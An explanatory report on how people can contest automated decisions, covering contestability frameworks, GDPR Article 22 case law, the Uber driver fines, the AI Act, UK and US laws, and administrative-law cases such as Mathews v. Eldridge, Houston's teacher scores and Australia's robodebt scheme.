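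In the version proposed by Dignum and colleagues, the two sides take turns, and their arguments range in strength from bare assertions to facts taken from the evidence. The dialogue ends when one side has no sufficiently strong reply. Much then depends on who ranks the evidence. If the city decides that the population register outweighs a private contract, D cannot defeat C, and the applicant loses with the same documents. Dignum and colleagues accept that an institution using this procedure would need a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and suggest that people should be able to contest the list too. The right to contest it seems essential, because otherwise the city could settle most disputes in advance. Turn-taking also favours the side that knows more arguments, which will usually be the city unless the applicant has an adviser.

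Researchers have built a prototype arbitrator along these lines, but Dignum and colleagues say the approach still needs testing in practice. Sarra would object in principle that a computer can show how it reached a decision but cannot justify it, so a person must answer the challenge. Current language models can discuss a challenge with the person who brings it. The objection is stronger against letting software make the final decision, because somebody has to be responsible for ranking the evidence.

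### Putting a number on contestability

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1. An organisation rates its system on eight components, divides each rating by the maximum, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the eight numbers. The paper's main example is hospital software that looks for disease in chest X-rays.

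| Component | Weight | What earns full marks | X-ray system | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model people can understand directly | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | Everyone affected can challenge, not only experts | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed, accessible and lasting logs | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | Protection from retaliation or harm for challengers | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
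| Adaptivity | 0.10 | The system keeps learning from challenges | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | Independent outside audits | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten practical aids, such as fee waivers and deadlines | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top ratings from users | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |

Only clinicians can raise a challenge. Patients have no way to appeal, and the hospital does not tell them they have a right to contest. The total score of 0.551 still makes the system look about halfway contestable, because the score is a sum and good marks for logs and explanations make up for the missing appeal.

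Moreira and colleagues calculate that a set of "moderately feasible" improvements would raise the score to 0.927. They count openness at its full 0.120, although they rate it only 1 out of 2 in the same row. Counting it at half lowers the total to 0.867, and if that rating is right, the hospital would reach this score while patients still could not challenge anything. The score would be better if it included the success rate of whichever group does worst when it challenges decisions, as their formal definition of contestability does. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. The eight components are a useful checklist, but the total could easily mislead a hospital board.

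### What happened when designers and officials tried it

Alfrink tested the framework's ideas in Amsterdam, using interviews and design exercises rather than a working system that made decisions about people. In 2022, seventeen civil servants watched a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that spots rubbish in the street. In the video, residents who object to the car get an explanation, argue with a city representative, and receive a decision on their complaint, after which the city improves the system.

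The officials broadly liked the idea but saw many obstacles inside their own organisation. Residents were already emailing development teams, who answered although it wasn't their job. One official recalled that colleagues had described a model as 80 percent accurate when the 0.8 measured how well the areas it marked in images overlapped with the correct ones. Supplier contracts typically ran for three years, so when the city realised it needed more transparency from a supplier, it had to wait for the next tender. More than half of the officials worked in innovation and research and mostly knew pilot projects, so people who run welfare services might have named other problems.

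Alfrink also held five workshops with 18 professional designers, who redesigned Amsterdam's planned system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They worked from a poster that illustrated the framework and presented the system as an arena for dispute. They produced ten concepts in sketching sessions of about 40 minutes, and Alfrink identified nine mechanisms in them. Only four fitted the intended idea, including letting people correct the data about them and varying the penalty with the circumstances. Three only gave people more information, and two gave the software more power. One proposal would calculate a fraud risk score for every resident every year, so designers given a guide to contestability may still propose more surveillance. Alfrink, who favours contestability, sorted the mechanisms, and no comparison group worked without the poster, so we cannot tell from the workshops whether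 it improved the designs.

Amsterdam's parking system is a more practical example, although the city added the means of challenge late. Camera cars read number plates and check whether drivers have paid. Officials realised only after the launch that some drivers, such as those stopping to unload, might deserve an exemption. The city then had inspectors review the photographs before issuing a fine, and built a website where drivers could see the pictures and object. A debate with delivery drivers beforehand would probably have raised the problem, so the case is consistent with Almada's argument. But some faults will appear only in use, so making a system easy to change after launch may matter as much as debating it thoroughly beforehand.

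### Theatre, cost and unequal complaints

Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single consultation can turn into "participation theater", in which people give their views and the developers carry on as planned. Critics could say the same of AI companies' public-input exercises. In Amsterdam, participation usually took place within individual projects, after politicians had already decided to use the technology. Officials also said that confident, well-educated residents tended to dominate, and the city sometimes paid people to take part. The framework proposes keeping the dispute going throughout development and making developers account for the choices that led to it. That helps only if the participants can change something. An organisation could show that they can by publishing each objection alongside what it changed in response, though a record with no changes would prove the critics right.

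Making decisions contestable costs money. Officials told Alfrink that the city would need staff who understood the systems well enough to answer residents, and that talking to everyone in person would often take too much work. One pointed to freedom of information requests, on which the city was two years behind. The University of Melbourne has raised the same worry about human review, because software can make decisions far faster than a team of people can reconsider them. Logging is cheaper than staff, but detailed logs contain personal data, which the city would otherwise have good reason to delete. It makes sense to spend the most on decisions that can leave people without an income or home, and to accept simpler arrangements for parking fines.

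People can also misuse the channels. Designers in the rental workshops worried that residents would report neighbours they were quarrelling with, and suggested considering who made a report and how many others had complained. Companies fear that openness will help users game their systems or help competitors copy them. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that where secrecy is justified, a trusted third party could inspect the model on the public's behalf.

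Honest complaints can distort a system too. Amsterdam's wealthier neighbourhoods report more litter, and so get better service than officials consider fair. Learning from objections could have the same effect. Suppose a city wrongly refuses 50 people in each of two districts. If half of them object in the richer district and a tenth in the poorer one, the city receives 25 justified objections from the first and 5 from the second. Developers who simply counted objections would conclude that the fault was five times as common in the richer district. People who don't object may still be dissatisfied. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey of social media users in which some of those who had not appealed said they didn't know how, or didn't expect a reply. The city could avoid the mistake by also checking a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

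## Rights to contest automated decisions in data-protection and AI law

In Europe, organisations must usually let people challenge serious automated decisions about them, even if the system's designers never planned for it. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The EU's highest court first interpreted the article in December 2023, more than five years after it took effect.

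### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Cancelling somebody's benefits has a legal effect, while recommending a film normally has no effect serious enough to count.

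Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR only gives people a right to object to solely automated decisions or generally prohibits such decisions. Under the first reading, a lender could automate every refusal and reconsider when someone complained. A prohibition would bind the lender even if nobody complained. The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted the second reading in its 2023 judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

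Despite the prohibition, a lender may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, the lender needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Europe's data-protection authorities interpret the word "necessary" narrowly in their guidelines, so automation is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same purpose by effective and less intrusive means. A lender that receives 40,000 applications a day therefore has a stronger case for automation than one that receives 40, which its staff could read.

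An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which may differ from these.

The regulation does not define "contest". It must mean more than getting a human to look at the case or stating one's own view, because Article 22 lists those separately. Sarra reads it as an argued exchange that ends in a reasoned answer, which would give the word a distinct meaning. But the article contains no test for when the organisation has to change its decision, and the human who intervenes can be one of its own employees. The organisation must, within a month, or three months if the request is complex, tell the person what it has done about it. A lender that rereads the file, disagrees with the applicant and explains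 why has probably done what the article requires.

An applicant who is still dissatisfied can complain to a data-protection authority, go to court, or claim compensation for harm. The authority can order the organisation to change its practices and can fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more.

### Finding out how software reached a decision

People need information to use these rights, and Article 15 entitles them to ask for it. They can get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also learn whether it makes solely automated decisions about them, and get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, treats these as separate rights to inspect the data and to learn how the organisation used it.

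The hypothetical loan applicant whose file still listed a repaid loan could get a copy of her data, see the wrong debt ratio, and have it corrected under Article 16. But she would have to think to request the copy, and might wait a month for a reply.

Lawyers argued for years about whether the right to learn about the logic behind automated decisions covered the reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the system. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but Article 22 does not, and a preamble cannot create a right on its own. Credit bureaus could also argue that someone else had made the decision.

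### Scores that other companies rely on

SCHUFA, a credit bureau, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay debts and supplies them to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the bureau what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the companies receiving it made the decisions.

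In December 2023, the Court held that the automated calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender made a decision. Under that argument, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain.

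Today, the Finnish credit applicant could argue that the scoring service had made an automated decision about him, and ask the service directly for the logic behind that decision.

The judgment also makes it harder for bureaus to operate lawfully. A bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores and hasn't asked for their explicit consent, so it needs a law that authorises its decisions. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised them.

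It is less clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the ruling applies. A bank that refuses 98 percent of applicants with low scores plainly draws strongly on the score. If it refuses 60 percent of them after looking at their income and savings, the answer is uncertain, and an applicant cannot know the percentage.

### Explanations and trade secrets

The second case, against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone operator relied on the company's automated credit assessment to refuse a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, and it resisted disclosing more, citing trade secrecy.

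In February 2025 the Court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough, which settles much of the old dispute. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't comply by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation.

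Pasquale's book describes an invented lender that trains a model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including their supermarket purchases and music playlists. Before using the data, the lender cleans it and deletes a record that an applicant called Alice visited a newspaper's website fifty times in one day, because it assumes her browser malfunctioned. Alice would learn almost nothing from a list of 500 weights. She could use a short account of which facts counted most against her and which, if any, the lender had changed or deleted.

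The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true and still lead the applicant to overlook the mistake. The right to a copy of the data reduces this risk when the data are wrong, but it helps less when they are accurate and the applicant suspects that the model is discriminatory.

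A company that wants to keep information secret must now give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision had done. This is fair to both sides, because the company's competitors learn nothing and it no longer judges its own claim. But an applicant who wants to know why she was refused a ten-euro phone contract may have to go through legal proceedings first, and the official who examines the model has to understand it.

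### The Uber drivers

The largest penalty for breaking Article 22 concerns drivers who lost access to their work. In 2020 La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights association, filed a collective complaint against Uber with CNIL, the French data-protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the complaint's subjects as the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority took over the case and opened its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing.

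The deactivations happened between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems monitored people's driving and their customer ratings. PPC Land reports that a flag from the software led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the software flagged suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. A driver might have had an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, but had no chance to give it before losing the account.

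The Dutch authority dealt with the complaint in parts. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. In August 2026 it fined the company another €824,990,000 for the automated decisions. It found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and deactivated them temporarily or permanently for low ratings, without any human involvement. These decisions affected drivers significantly because drivers could not earn money through the app while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had violated the right to be informed, as The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports.

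Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine, and says it will appeal. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that few drivers were affected, since only 126 in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That count leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud and anyone deactivated in other years, so the fine per affected driver is lower than the roughly €6.5 million that 126 drivers would imply. The authority based the amount on Uber's turnover in 2025, as the GDPR allows, because a fine that only matched the drivers' losses would hardly deter a company of Uber's size.

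One complaint has produced three fines totalling more than €1.1 billion, none of which goes to the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The third fine came at least three and a half years after the last deactivation. A short phone call with someone at Uber who could restore the account would have done more for a driver who needed it back within a week of deactivation.

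The case shows that Article 22 can change how a large company treats people, but it took an association, a data-rights group and two regulators six years. Few of the drivers could have pursued the case alone.

### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the start of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take such decisions "only where" one of the existing exceptions applies. It would also add that a decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

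EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise described a move away from the general ban. The change from "right not to be subject" to "only where" matters less than they suggest, because a decision outside the exceptions would still be illegal and the rights to human intervention and to contest would remain. The addition about contracts is more important. An applicant can currently argue that a lender with 40 applications a day doesn't need to automate its refusals, but under the proposal the lender could reply that it makes no difference whether staff could have read the applications.

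The Commission argues that its proposal would provide legal certainty, since companies currently can't be sure when automation counts as necessary. This uncertainty is a problem for a company that has to decide before it builds a system. The proposal would resolve it in the company's favour, and applicants would have to rely on challenging decisions after they are made.

The proposal is not law and may never be. National governments dropped the change to Article 22 from their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In Parliament, a joint draft report of June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October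 2026, but talks can't begin until Parliament has adopted its own, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. Until the two sides agree on a final text, the present Article 22 applies.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do little for someone whose case a human decided with the help of software. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to cover such people too. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if an employee makes the final choice. The areas listed in the Act include education, employment, credit, public benefits and migration. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider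 that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the AI Act then requires the organisation to explain what role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". The duty falls on whoever uses the system, such as a bank or an employer, rather than on its developer. Article 86 adds nothing if another EU law already gives the person this right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling it matters mostly for decisions in which a human took part. It does not provide for human review or require the organisation to reconsider the decision. Pasquale doubts whether the Act's requirements for credit scoring will survive claims of trade secrecy any better than the GDPR's did.

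Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed much of the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to the listed high-risk systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not seem to cover it.

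A bank could still argue that the right has no effect until then. The rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in section 1 of Chapter III, and if that rule doesn't apply yet, no listed system is legally high-risk. An applicant could answer that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to the list, which is already part of the Act, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right too. The applicant's reading fits the structure of the delay better, but the bank's is plausible, and a court will probably have to decide.

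Even if the applicant is right, few people will be able to use Article 86 before December 2027. The EU did postpone section 3, which contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. An applicant who doesn't know that the bank used such a system is unlikely to ask what role it played.

### Britain, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. An organisation may now take most significant decisions by software alone, without having to show that one of the old exceptions applies. Decisions that use sensitive data are still restricted. For these, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or permitted by law.

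In return, the organisation must tell people about every significant decision made solely by automated means, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British applicants have therefore lost most of their protection against being judged by software alone, but they can still challenge the decision. They have gained in one respect, because these safeguards also cover decisions that a law authorises. If a public body made the decision, people can ask the courts to review it under ordinary administrative law.

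California's SB 947 covers only employers' decisions to discipline or dismiss workers, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

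This review takes place before the dismissal, but the worker gets the written notice only afterwards, so the reviewer may confirm a record that the worker could have corrected. The notice discloses that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. It also tells the worker whom to contact and how to request a description of the data. An earlier bill would have required employers to tell workers about such systems in advance, but the governor vetoed it in 2025, calling its notification requirements unfocused. Penalties under SB 947 are up to $500 per violation, and only public officials can enforce the law, so workers cannot sue under it.

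Colorado is still writing the rules for its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. The state's Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 that covers disclosure, data correction and reconsideration, among other topics. *Making review rights usable* (Thornhill, 2026), a public comment on the draft, points out that an applicant learns little from being told that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer says it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the figure or question the requirement. Thornhill also asks for reviewers with authority to change the outcome, protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and records, made at the time of the decision, of what a human decision-maker actually considered.

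The other laws differ a good deal in what sets them off and what a person can get from them:

| Law | Trigger | Explanation | Review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The person's data and an intelligible account of the logic, on request | Human intervention and a right to contest, if the organisation relies on a contract or consent | Complaint to a regulator, court action, compensation |
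| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | None | Complaint to a regulator, but nothing that reopens the decision |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a right to contest | Complaint to a regulator, court action, compensation |
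| California SB 947 | Dismissal or discipline based primarily on an automated system | Notice after the decision, and a description of the data on request | A person must corroborate the output before the employer acts | Penalties that only public officials can seek |

### When a person signs off

Under both the GDPR and the UK rules, people have the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision only if software made it alone. This gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process, even if that person does nothing useful. Suppose a benefits office has an official approve 300 automated refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. If these legally count as human decisions, the official's brief check removes the claimants' right to have a person review their case.

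SmarterArticles quotes two researchers on this arrangement. Ben Wagner called it "quasi-automation", in which people rubber-stamp an otherwise automated process. Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in such a system a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for its failures as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The employee whose name is on a refusal letter may have had no say over the model or the cut-off.

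Regulators have tried to rule out token human review. Under the European authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The California privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions similarly require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and be able to change the decision. British law requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. It also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, so they could set a demanding standard or accept a quick look as enough.

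The official with 96 seconds could fail the European test, even with full authority to reverse a refusal, because nobody can read a complicated file in that time. In a simpler case, ten seconds may be enough for a parking inspector to see from a photograph that a driver was unloading. Time alone therefore does not settle whether a review meets the test, and it would be more informative to know how often the reviewers disagree with the software and what they look at besides its result. A reviewer who never disagrees may be approving results without checking them, or may be checking a very accurate system.

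Courts have found such claims hard to judge. In a separate case from the one that led to the fine, drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the automated findings. A district court accepted this in 2021 and held that Article 22 did not apply. An appeal court disagreed in 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. The drivers had no way of knowing how Uber's staff had handled their cases, so the result depended largely on which side had the burden of proof. It makes sense to put this burden on the company, which can keep a record of each review, as Thornhill proposes for Colorado.

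The SCHUFA ruling offers another way to challenge a decision when human review is only a token step. If a bank employee always follows a bureau's score, the applicant can treat the score itself as the automated decision, without having to show that the employee did nothing. This clearly works when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. It may not work when a single company does both, because the Court was concerned that applicants would otherwise lose protection when those steps were split between two companies.

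Lawmakers could avoid the problem by giving people the same rights whenever a decision affects them seriously, whoever or whatever made it. Organisations would then gain nothing by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them, and people would be as well protected from careless officials as from careless software. But an employer that reads 500 applications for one job would have to be ready to reconsider 499 rejections, including those it had already considered carefully. California's test of whether an employer "primarily" relied on a system is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers many decisions that a human formally made, but employers and officials will have to argue about what "primarily" means, much as they have argued in Europe about "solely".

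## What administrative law adds: reasons, hearings and limited remedies

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. A benefits office has to obey it whether an official made the decision, a program did, or an official signed what the program recommended, so it matters much less whether software decided "solely" or "primarily". Private companies mostly fall outside administrative law, and neither the Finnish lender nor Uber owed anyone a hearing under it. It still matters to people who want to challenge companies, because judges have had to work out how far a court can correct someone else's decision without making the decision itself.

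### What a public body owes people

The first duty is to give notice. An agency that plans to stop a payment generally has to tell the person why, early enough for them to reply. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) cites an American ruling that written notice must be "in terms comprehensible to the claimant". It recommends that agencies notify the public before adopting an automated system, and later notify each person whose case the system helped to decide. The early notice lets people object before the system harms many people. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) reports that people in Britain often don't know that an AI system is affecting them.

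A hearing can be anything from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court required a trial-like hearing for people about to lose welfare payments. The recipient may question hostile witnesses, speak in person and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official must decide using only the law and the evidence from the hearing. These protections work badly when the main evidence comes from a computer program, because the recipient can cross-examine the caseworker who reads out the result but may learn nothing about how the program produced it.

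Under *Goldberg*, the official must also give reasons. British law imposes no general duty to do so, as the Supreme Court judge Sales explains in *AI and Public Law* (2025), but some statutes require reasons, and so do courts where fairness demands it. Judges distrust reasons that an official comes up with after someone sues. Sales would be somewhat more lenient about automated decisions, since explaining each one when it is made could make the system much slower. That seems reasonable if the office keeps a log from which it can rerun the decision, because the explanation then doesn't depend on an official's memory.

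Officials must consider what the law makes relevant, ignore what it makes irrelevant, and stay willing to make exceptions. If a housing law requires officers to consider an applicant's health, but the program that ranks applicants has no field for health, an officer who simply adopts the ranking acts unlawfully, even if every figure in it is right.

A judge also needs a record of how the office decided. British courts seldom order public bodies to hand over documents. They rely on a duty of candour, which requires the body to disclose the relevant facts even if they damage its case. But claimants normally have at most three months to sue, which is very little time to find out how a program works. Sales suggests that the duty should begin before the lawsuit when an automated system made the decision, and that judges should be more willing to extend the deadline.

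### How much procedure is enough

Eldridge, an American worker, had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stopped the payments. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but the process took more than a year. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

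The Supreme Court ruled against him. Writing for the majority, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, listed three factors that courts still weigh when they decide how much procedure a public body owes:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of it, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

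Powell accepted that losing the benefit could cause hardship. But eligibility did not depend on financial need, so claimants might have other income, and those who eventually won received the payments they had missed. Whether someone qualified depended mostly on medical reports, which an official can assess on paper. Hearings before every cut-off would have cost money, and the government would have kept paying ineligible people until their hearings. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

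The two sides cited very different error rates. Reviewers had reversed 58.6 percent of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, but only 3.3 percent of decisions overall. Powell gave these figures little weight, partly because claimants could submit new medical evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't show that the agency had been careless.

The test can give a different result when software cuts off benefits. In the 2000s, Colorado's benefits software denied Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. The private interest was very strong, since back payments don't make up for missed cancer treatment. The risk of error was also extreme, because the software would wrongly reject every eligible woman above the limits.

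The value of additional procedure depends on the kind of procedure. A hearing about one woman's income would have achieved nothing, because the software had her income right. She needed to see the limit it had applied, so that she or an adviser could compare it with the statute. Printing that limit on the notice would have cost the state very little. On these facts, the three factors strongly favour disclosing the rule before stopping her cover, and support a full oral hearing less strongly.

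The balance is harder to strike if only an expert can work out what the software did. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that the *Mathews* test is poorly suited to such cases, because the cost of deciphering a system is high and immediate, while the benefit builds up over many corrected decisions. If an expert charges $150,000 and the claimant stands to lose $4,000, a judge who considers only her case will refuse to order the inspection. But if the same fault has cut off 1,000 people, the inspection costs $150 for each of them and is clearly worthwhile. Powell wrote that procedure should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases", which gives a judge grounds for counting the other 999. However, the claimant would first have to show that those people exist, which is difficult because she usually has only her own file.

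### Rules made by programmers

American law treats decisions about individuals differently from general rules. In 1908 the Supreme Court required a hearing for Denver property owners whose special tax depended on their own circumstances. In 1915 it refused one to people who objected to an across-the-board tax, because everyone affected by a general rule can't have a direct say in it. For many general rules, agencies must instead publish a proposal and consider public comments.

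Citron argues that software both makes general rules and applies them to individuals, without the safeguards for either. Programmers rarely intend to make policy, but they change rules when they translate them into code, and officials then apply the code. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid to pregnant women in violation of federal law, and another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems in violation of state law. Newspapers reported another incorrect rule, concerning cancer, in 2005, but the state took about two years to correct it. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

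Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the results, so the system was not fully automated. Citron's explanation is that people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Some caseworkers who did notice errors had to enter invented data to get the right result.

American law exempts interpretations of existing rules from public comment, and an agency could reply that its code is only an interpretation. That argument has some merit when a programmer picks one of two reasonable meanings of a vague word, though public comments on the choice might still be useful, but it fails when the code contradicts a statute. But a comment period would not have made Colorado's rules lawful, and the state could not have consulted anyone about mistakes it didn't know its programmers had made. Citron's more practical suggestion is that agencies look for such errors themselves instead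 of waiting for claimants to prove them. Colorado tested its system in a few counties for only 20 days before introducing it statewide.

### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved compared with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept the method secret, even from the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and by 2013–14 a quarter of them were leaving each year. The district divided each score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and put teachers with a result below −2 in the lowest category. A teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although there was no meaningful difference between their scores.

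The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, Education Week (2017) reports. Teachers facing dismissal already had a right to a hearing, a representative and cross-examination. But according to the judge's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), they had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The district admitted that it had never audited the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. Even when the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct the score, because it would have had to pay to reanalyze every teacher, which might have changed everyone's results.

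The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples were destroyed. They could question the laboratory's director but couldn't have the samples tested again, and an appeal court found this unfair. The Houston judge let the teachers' procedural claim proceed for the same reason. He dismissed their claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, on the ground that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

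The teachers could therefore object that they could not check the scores, but not that the method was poor. That objection was enough in practice. The case settled in October 2017, and the American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The problem was exposed by a lawsuit backed by a union with more than 6,100 members, which could pay for experts and compel the district to answer questions.

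### Robodebt and the rulings nobody saw

Under Australia's robodebt scheme, if people didn't supply payslips, the government took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an annual income of A$26,000. The software would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

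The fault was obvious to anyone who knew about the averaging, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might be unlawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each decision bound the government only in that case. The government didn't appeal, so it avoided a public ruling from a higher level. When a legal aid service brought a test case for one woman in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated her debt and dropped it.

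A second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, succeeded. The government had demanded about A$2,750 from her and taken her tax refund to pay it. In November 2019 it conceded that the demand was unlawful. A Federal Court judge later found that the scheme had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Besides the refunds, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in a class-action settlement and, in September 2025, another A$475 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

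The scheme might have ended more than two years earlier if a rule had required the tribunal to publish its decisions, or had required the government to either appeal a ruling against a whole method or stop using that method.

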